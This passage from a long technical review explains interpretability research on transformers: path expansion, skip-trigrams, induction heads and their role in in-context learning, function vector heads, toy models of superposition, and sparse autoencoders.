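Treating the head as the basic unit worked well in these models, but it is less safe in others. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, have several unrelated roles. Researchers are also still developing ways to examine heads in large models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for this, modelled on the displays researchers already use for neurons and features.

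### One layer as a sum of paths

The simplest model in the paper has no layers. One matrix, W_E, turns the present token into a vector, and another, W_U, turns that vector straight into logits. If t is the present token, written as a list of 50,000 zeros with a 1 in the token's place, the whole model is W_U W_E t. It has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

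An attention layer adds a term for each head. At position i in the text, the logits are

logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_(j ≤ i) A_h(i, j) · W_U W_OV,h W_E t_j

The first term is the direct path, which is the zero-layer model again. In the second term, h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to and including i. A_h(i, j) is the share of head h's attention at position i that goes to position j. The head uses the matrix W_OV,h to read information at position j and write it at position i.

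The formula comes from multiplying out a bracket. After the attention layer, the residual stream is the sum of the token's own vector and the output of every head. W_U multiplies this sum, so each term has its own path from a token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues called this path expansion, and it shows why they wanted so few layers. Most of their models had 12 heads per layer, which gives 13 paths through one layer and 169 through two, and would give 13^10, or about 138 billion, through ten.

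The attention shares come from

A_h(i, j) = softmax over j of (t_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK,h W_E t_j)

The expression in brackets is the attention score. The head makes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier token, then multiplies them to get the score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger shares.

Two tables describe each head. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK,h W_E, gives an attention score for every pair of present and earlier tokens, which determines the tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV,h W_E, gives the effect that each earlier token, if attended to, has on the logit of every possible next token. One can separate the two circuits by recording the attention shares in one run of the model and holding them fixed in a second. The logits in the second run then depend linearly on the tokens.

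Combining one entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, a pattern such as "keep … in mind". When "keep" appears somewhere earlier and "in" is the current token, the head raises the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues found such patterns by searching the tables for large entries. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier and "K" is the current token, the head raises the logit of "nes", as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament.

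Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means raising the logit of a token that had already appeared. Some of this copying depended on quirks in how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" is usually a single token that includes the space before it, but after an opening quotation mark there is no space, so the name splits into "R" and "alph". At that "R", some heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

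### A mistake one can read from the weights

The same tables show why a head must sometimes make bad predictions. Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its effect on a next token is the attention it gives to "keep" multiplied by the OV entry for that next token. The attention depends on "keep" and the present token, while the OV entry depends on "keep" and the next token. Because neither depends on all three words, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

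With made-up numbers, let the head give "keep" half its attention from "in" and 40% from "at", and let the OV entries be 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

| Present token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

When the head raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Different weights in the head would not prevent this, because attention shares are always positive. To raise "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", the head needs positive OV entries from "keep" to both words, and those entries also raise each word after the other preposition. Another head can compensate, or the direct path can lower "bay" after "in", but the direct path does this in every text, whether or not "keep" appeared earlier.

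Elhage and colleagues saw such errors often, though they chose their most striking examples. They thought the model probably performed better overall with these errors than it would have without them, but did not measure how much the errors hurt its performance. The failure is small but unusually well explained. Judging from the model's outputs alone, a preference for "in bay" would look like noise, but the weights show that a single head can't avoid it.

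Skip-trigrams, however, don't show how tokens affect each other's share of attention. The shares must add up to 1, so when one token gets more, the others get less. "Keep" can also mean the main tower of a castle, so a head might have an attention score of 5 for "keep" and 10 for "castle", and an OV circuit that does nothing with "castle". If both words appear and the head ignores everything else, "castle" gets more than 99% of the attention and the effect of "keep … in mind" almost disappears. The entries for "keep" no longer predict what the head does, even though they haven't changed.

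Elhage and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the available tokens, but they did not pursue the point. Because tokens compete for attention, a one-layer model with two heads can compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds. A reader of the tables therefore also needs to know which tokens tend to occur together.

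### Measuring copying with eigenvalues

The tables are also too large to inspect entry by entry, with about 2.5 billion entries in a single OV table, so the team used eigenvalues to summarize whether a head mostly copies. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If an OV table has an eigenvector made up of plural words and the eigenvalue is positive, plural words raise the logits of plural words. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues that leaned strongly positive. This agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables by hand.

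Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not a proof. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the effects of each token on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues only guarantee copying on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this and tried other measures, which also suggested copying.

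### How two layers make an induction head

In a one-layer model, an attention head's attention is based on comparing the current token with each earlier token. The comparison doesn't include what came just before the earlier token, so the head can copy a word to a place where that word is generally plausible, but it can't easily retrieve what followed the current token last time.

Two layers can do this with an induction head. Take the text "red kite blue red", where the natural guess for the next word is "kite". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and adds a copy of what it finds there:

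| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing useful |
| 2 | kite | "red" |
| 3 | blue | "kite" |
| 4 | red | "blue" |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, "red". Its keys come from what the previous-token head added, so the query matches the key at position 2. The head attends there and copies the token, which raises the logit of "kite". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

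Path expansion turns this into a formula. For an ideal previous-token head, the relevant part of the induction head's attention score is

score(i, j) = t_iᵀ W t_(j−1), where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK,2 W_OV,1 W_E

Here W_QK,2 belongs to the induction head and W_OV,1 to the previous-token head. If the entries of W that pair a token with itself are large, the score is high whenever the token before position j is the same as the current token. The first layer contributes the shift from j to j − 1.

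Theoretical work supports the claim that having only one layer is a real handicap. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation* (2025) reports a result by Sanford and colleagues that, for a one-layer transformer to perform this task, the number of heads multiplied by the size of the vectors and the number of bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A large enough one-layer model could therefore manage on short texts. *Attention with Markov* describes experiments on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, and single-layer ones did not.

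### Testing the explanation

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where induction heads helped predict the later pieces of names such as "Dursley". One famous paragraph is weak evidence, so they also gave the model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together could not help the model predict these tokens. On the repeats, the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. This strongly supports the proposed algorithm, though it can't show that the heads do nothing else in ordinary text.

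The second test used only the weights. If the explanation is right, an induction head needs a QK term that matches a token with itself and an OV circuit that copies, and both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the team plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were positive.

They considered whether this was circular, because they had chosen these heads for their unusually strong connection to the first layer. Their answer, which seems fair, was that a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not require the OV circuits to copy.

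However, the measure they had used to pick out the heads was wrong. A first-layer head can affect a second-layer head through the second-layer head's query, key or value, the vector that carries what the head copies. The team called these Q-, K- and V-composition, and meant to measure each by multiplying the relevant matrices and taking the Frobenius norm of the product, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, their software changed the order of multiplication. This is harmless when computing eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm, since two matrices can multiply to zero in one order and not in the other.

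The original figure showed only K-composition with one first-layer head, the previous-token head. The faulty calculation had accidentally measured something very close to induction and filtered out most other connections. The corrected figure still shows the strong connection to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. This could help them match longer phrases. The basic explanation of induction still held, but Olah wrote in the correction that the model contained more composition than it had seemed to.

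The paper also tested V-composition separately. When one head copies information that another head has already moved, the pair acts like an extra head. Two layers of 12 heads each contain 144 such pairs, which together could matter a lot even if each mattered little. The researchers recorded the attention shares and held them fixed, then measured the model's error using only the direct path, after adding paths through one head, and after adding paths through two heads. The pairs made little difference to the error, and most of the benefit came from single heads in the second layer. Because the attention shares were fixed throughout, this test doesn't measure the effect of K-composition, which induction depends on.

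Other researchers have since used attention-only models similarly, with mixed results. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes a circuit that predicts the names of a function's arguments when they recur in its documentation. The circuit has three levels of composition, and one of its attention heads has different functions in different parts of the text. It recovers at most half of the model's performance, so a four-layer model was difficult to explain fully even without MLP layers.

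Adhikari (2025) simplified further in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, training small models only on a symbolic version of one task. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. A single layer with two heads was enough to solve it, but a model trained on ordinary text may well solve it in another way.

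### Did the authors fully understand the one-layer model?

Elhage and colleagues asked whether the one-layer model showed that people can fully understand at least the simplest transformer, and answered that it depends on what "fully" means. They thought there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", and that they understood the model in the way someone can understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing what a query does.

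That claim is probably a little too strong, because tokens compete for attention, but the formula for the model includes this competition. The harder problem was the size of the tables. Elhage and colleagues could say what every weight was for, but found far more than anyone could hold in their head without a better way to summarise it.

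## Did the mechanism found in tiny models turn up in large ones?

Elhage and colleagues had explained induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model that had no practical use. These heads predict that whatever followed the current token last time will follow it again. In March 2022, a team with many of the same members published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study of 34 transformers, including ordinary language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The paper claimed that large models contain induction heads and, more tentatively, that these heads account for most of the models' ability to learn from the text in their prompt. Later research has confirmed that the heads exist, but much of it counts against the second claim.

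### Finding the heads

MLP layers made it too hard to identify induction heads from the weights, so Olsson and colleagues identified them by their behaviour. Like Elhage and colleagues, they used repeated random tokens, in this case a sequence of 25 tokens repeated four times. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that induction would predict (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying).

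The small models had one to six layers, and only some included MLPs. Six ordinary models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed at every size, except in the standard one-layer models, where they can't form.

Another researcher, Tom Lieberum, soon ran the same test on public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. More recently, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reported strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covered, with prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

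But a different circuit can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 replaces the previous-token head with one that finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the position right after that one. A researcher who searched GPT-2 only for the tiny model's circuit could have missed this mechanism. A precise description of the behaviour carried over best from the tiny model, and anyone could test for that behaviour in another transformer with a string of random tokens.

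### An abrupt change early in training

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later parts. Olsson and colleagues measured it using the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Their score was how much lower the average loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

During training, this score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The jump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, somewhat earlier in the small models. For the large models, this was only 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The researchers called this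 a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The standard one-layer model showed none of these changes.

In the opening of *Harry Potter*, again used as an example, the model was much better at completing "Dursleys" after the jump but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley", so the model now predicted that name again. An induction head would cause both changes.

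Still, two things can appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine attention heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. They also had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each large model from across training, compared with 200 of each small one, so they could date changes in the large models much less precisely.

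### Causal evidence in small models

To go beyond timing, the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction without help from an earlier one. They mixed each token's key with the key of its predecessor:

new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the jump, it should now appear in a one-layer model and come earlier in a two-layer one, and both happened. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump. It is weaker evidence about a 40-layer model, where several mechanisms may do the same job.

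The team also removed heads from the small models one at a time, which is called ablation. They set a head's output to zero, held all the attention shares fixed, and measured the score again, more than 50,000 times in total. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because the heads' contributions add up.

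MLP layers make ablations harder to interpret, since removing a head can also disrupt neurons that depend on it. In *Reading Without a Reader*, for example, removing the top induction head from a 70-million-parameter model damaged copying, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth damaged it more. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models, partly because the compute required grows faster than the size of the model.

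They rated their own six arguments separately for each kind of model. These are the ratings for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the jump appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
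| Removing the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No test |
| Some induction heads do abstract tasks | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism ought to help | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| Small and large models look alike | No rating | No rating | Analogy |

The abstract called the evidence "preliminary and indirect", which fairly describes the right-hand column. The case was already good for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something in large models, because a head that copies repeated text must help wherever text repeats.

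### Few-shot learning and function vectors

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and then a new case. Olsson and colleagues preferred their score because it didn't depend on a choice of tasks.

The choice of score turned out to matter a great deal, and the paper's own results hinted at the problem. After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. The score therefore probably misses much of what makes the large model useful.

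Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task demonstrated by the examples. A function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without examples in the prompt. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, replaced the head's output with its average, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

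They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, ranked by either induction score or function vector score, and tested it on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models.

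The two types of head were mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads also removed some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot.

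The loss-based score gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. So Olsson and colleagues were largely right about what they measured, and the dispute is partly about terminology.

I find this convincing evidence that pure copying heads aren't the main source of few-shot ability. It is weaker evidence against Olsson and colleagues' broader idea that some induction heads also do abstract work, because Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, which included any heads that do both.

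Their results also show why causal evidence from a tiny model can mislead, since an ablation can't rule out a rival mechanism that the model is too small to contain. Olsson and colleagues saw almost no other mechanism that could drive in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only model. In Yin and Steinhardt's 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and function vector heads had larger effects only in larger models.

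Architecture and training matter as well as size. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard 36-layer model, one grew from four layers to 36 as the researchers duplicated blocks of layers during training, and one ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks, but less for the loss-based score. The grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the standard model. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

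Function vector heads may be of two kinds. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into heads that write the task and heads that partly cancel it, based on tests in three Pythia models.

### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads could still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads first had high induction scores, which later declined. The researchers speculated that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

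To find out, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the passage, since an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss and removed most of the incentive to copy.

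The altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's, and the abrupt change early in training disappeared. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require information beyond the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, its accuracy averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers excluded prompts that happened to include the right answer in an earlier example, the altered model did better than the normal one, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

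They also checked whether the altered model copied badly only because it had learned from fewer tokens. In training a third model, they ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the altered one.

This is the best evidence so far against treating the phase change as the start of in-context learning in general. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the loss-based score only at positions that copying couldn't predict, even the normal model showed no sudden jump. But accuracy was low in both models, the main comparison used one training run of each, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment can't show that few-shot learning needs no induction at all.

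Some abilities also arrive much later than the phase change. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with prompts that defined word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations on made-up words, and asked for the fourth. About a third of the models tended to copy the wrong ending from the most similar example. Saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, showed that between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training, the requested value began to influence the answer more than that example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. The phase change that Olsson and colleagues reported was over by 5 billion tokens, though in different models.

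### Copying by meaning

Olsson and colleagues had already proposed that induction might be "fuzzy", matching similar things as well as identical ones. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that passed the random-token test and also attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another head handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

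These were a few chosen examples. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) has since proved that a two-layer induction circuit can perform soft matching. With large attention weights, the circuit requires an exact match, and with smaller ones it also gives some weight to partial matches. The proof does not show that trained models use this circuit for translation.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) searched four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy whole words by meaning. A word like "waxwing" can take up three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers looked for heads that raised the probability of a later token in the word, which suggests that these heads carry the whole concept. These concept heads tended to attend to the end of the word, while a token-copying head attends to the next token it will copy. The strongest heads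 of the two types overlapped little.

Ablation clearly separated the roles of concept heads and token heads in Llama-2-7B. Without its top concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could still translate after losing its top token heads, but it failed to copy nonsense. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. Results in two of the other models were similar to Llama-2-7B's, but Pythia's were less clear.

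Concept heads also differ from function vector heads, although heads' scores on the two measures are weakly correlated. The researchers copied the output of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, and the model answered with the Chinese for "child". When they transferred the output of function vector heads between translation prompts, the language changed but the meaning stayed the same. So in translation, concept heads carry the word and function vector heads carry the instruction. This supports the idea that induction extends to meanings, but suggests that large models mostly use separate heads for literal copying.

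Literal induction heads remain important where exact order matters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot recall of ordered lists more than removing random heads did.

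The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle. That seems right for copying, and perhaps for concept heads. It is harder to defend for function vector heads, which supply a representation of the task that other parts of the model use to compute the answer.

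## What can networks built for study teach about ordinary ones?

The tiny transformers that revealed induction heads had no MLP layers, because Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress with those layers than with attention heads. The likely obstacle was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition had also held up the work on InceptionV1. Researchers had already proposed the idea by 2022, but nobody had clearly shown it in a neural network. It would explain InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons, but nobody could check this because nobody had a list of the features the network used.

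Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), a team from Anthropic and Harvard, got around this by choosing the features themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained very small networks on lists of random numbers, with each number standing for one feature. These networks did nothing useful and, unlike the attention-only transformers, had not learned from real text, but the researchers knew exactly what information went in and could look for it in the weights.

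### Storing more features than dimensions

The input is a list of n numbers, x_1 to x_n. Each represents a feature, which might be a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because most real features seem to be sparse. Most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

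The network has to compress the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, then reconstruct the originals:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with one column per feature. Column W_i is the direction in the m-dimensional space that represents feature i, and the transposed matrix Wᵀ reads the features back out. The bias b holds one constant per feature. ReLU is the rule that turns negative totals into zero, as in InceptionV1. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature and summed over inputs:

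L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

For comparison, the team trained a version without the ReLU. It stored only the m most important features, one per dimension, no matter how sparse the inputs were.

The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. As the inputs grew sparser, it stored more features than it had dimensions. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. With no sparsity, it stored two features at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

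### Five features on a plane

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the five features are equally important and each is present 5% of the time, which was enough to produce a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart. Let each direction start with length 1. The entries of WᵀW are then the cosines of the angles between features: 1 for a feature with itself, cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.809 for the rest.

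If feature 1 is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, the network computes:

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | WᵀWx | After the ReLU | ReLU with a bias of −0.309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.691 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |

The values for features 2 to 5 should all be zero, and their departure from zero is called interference. Without the ReLU, the squared error adds up to 1.5. This is worse than storing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three, which would give an average error of 0.6, because the error would be 0 in two cases out of five and 1 in the other three. The ReLU removes the two large negative values and reduces the pentagon's error to 0.191, which makes it much better than dropping three features.

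A bias of −0.309 removes the remaining interference, but it also reduces the correct value to 0.691. The network can compensate by lengthening its vectors. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, it reconstructs a feature of strength 1 perfectly but outputs 0 for a feature of strength 0.3. A smaller bias works better on average. Averaged over strengths from 0 to 1, the squared error is 0.064 with unit vectors and no bias, 0.032 with the bias of −0.447, and 0.018 with a bias of −0.2 and a squared length of 1.2. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned a slight negative bias, with weights adjusted to compensate.

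All this assumes that only one feature is present. If features 1 and 3 both appear at strength 1, a network with unit vectors and no bias outputs 0.191 for each of them but 0.618 for feature 2, which is absent. When each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more appear together in only about 2% of inputs, so the network can tolerate this error. In dense data it would make such errors constantly.

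### How much of this happens in real networks?

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic result, as they reported in comments published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. But Redwood found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the smallest case, which has two features in one dimension and no bias, and found a solution that the original team had missed, in which both features point the same way.

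When Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and other regular shapes. They thought this seemed "too elegant to be true" and might well be partly a quirk of the toy model. Real features also differ in importance and often occur together, which distorts the shapes.

The pentagon network also has no real neurons, because one can rotate its two dimensions without changing its output. To study polysemantic neurons, the team added a ReLU to the hidden layer. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, but some represented several when the features were sparser, and both kinds could exist in the same network. In another variant, the network had to compute the absolute value of each input, which takes two neurons per feature to do exactly. With 100 features, 40 neurons and sparse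 enough inputs, it usefully approximated the absolute value for more than 40 features. So a network can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them.

These results fit some facts about ordinary networks. The later layers of InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons than the early ones, and they detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Neurons in a transformer's first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. If they distinguish uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, their features would be very sparse. But the researchers already knew these facts when they built the toy model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

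Another network built for study tested the paper's assumption that networks represent features as directions, and at first it seemed to be a counterexample. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer on random legal games of the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a small neural network, but not with a linear probe, which looks for a single direction. Olah suggested that the transformer's directions might represent different features from the ones they were looking for. In another comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda reported that this was right. Because the network plays both sides, it represents each square as holding the current player's piece or the opponent's, rather than a black or white piece. A linear probe that looked for these features could read the board. This is good evidence that features are directions,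 but not much evidence about superposition.

### Recovering the features

In a toy model the researchers know the right answer, so they can also use it to test methods for undoing superposition. The main method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. For an activation vector a, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e)

â = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length 1 from a learned dictionary, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons. f_i is the strength of entry i, W_e is a matrix of weights, and b_d and b_e are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

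|a − â|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations. The second, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, penalises the total strength of the entries, so the autoencoder tends to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them.

The pentagon shows why this can work. Suppose the dictionary contains the five original directions and the activation is feature 1 at strength 1. The autoencoder can represent it as one entry with strength 1. It could also represent it as a sum of features 2 and 5, each at strength 1.618, for a total of 3.236. The penalty favours the first description, which is the true one.

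Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the company Conjecture trained an autoencoder on artificial data made from known features, and it learned directions almost identical to those features. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or weren't trained for long enough.

Researchers still use toy models to check newer tools. One such tool is the cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and is used to trace circuits through ordinary language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested it on a toy network that computed with true and false values in known steps. The tool could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour. This error could be detected because the toy network's steps were known, which they would not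 have been in an ordinary model.

Other recent toy models are about weights rather than activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied weights that are side effects of superposition, like the 0.309 between neighbours in the pentagon. They consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's output on one text to describing its circuits in general.

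### The digit classifiers

Anthropic's team began its work on methods for recovering features with a problem it expected to be easier than language, classifying the handwritten digits of MNIST. A network for this task is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but adding even one hidden layer makes it difficult.

The team trained fully connected networks with one to three layers and 16 to 64 neurons per layer, and tried several algorithms for recovering their features. Anthropic reported in an informal update in January 2024 that recovering them was harder than expected. Many of the recovered features looked sensible. Each matched one way of drawing a digit, and a feature for a particular kind of 0 raised the network's score for 0. The team found no features for parts of digits, such as lines and loops, which it would expect in the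 early layers of a convolutional network.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether these were features of the network or just groups of similar drawings. They had hoped that the error would fall quickly as they added features and then level off, which would have suggested how many features there really were, but it didn't. To reconstruct the activations well, they needed either many features active at once or about as many features as there were images, and a list with an entry for nearly every image doesn't explain much about the network.

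By the time of the update, the team had moved on to language models. It noted that researchers had explained parts of more sophisticated networks, like InceptionV1, but had made little progress with the MLP layers of small networks trained on real data. The team suggested that superposition could be the reason, or that small models might be "pathological in some way" and lack "crisp abstractions".

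Nobody has shown which explanation is right, but the second is plausible. A network with a few dozen neurons may do well enough by comparing each image with rough templates, without learning anything as general as a loop. InceptionV1 had to separate 1,000 categories, so reusable parts were probably more useful to it. In any case, the digit classifiers were far smaller than InceptionV1 and harder to understand, so size is a poor guide when choosing a network to study.

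### One layer of a language model

The next network was also built for study but learned from real text. It was a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described it as, in some sense, the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". Without the MLP layer, it would have been one of the models that Elhage and colleagues could write out as a sum of paths.

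Elhage and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition, which they expected to perform worse but be very useful for research. They forced most neurons to be inactive at any moment, in some cases all but one. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

Bricken and colleagues used a simple example to show why a neuron can have two meanings even without superposition. Suppose four situations are equally common, each is always followed by a different word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network predicts that word with certainty and splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the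 loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

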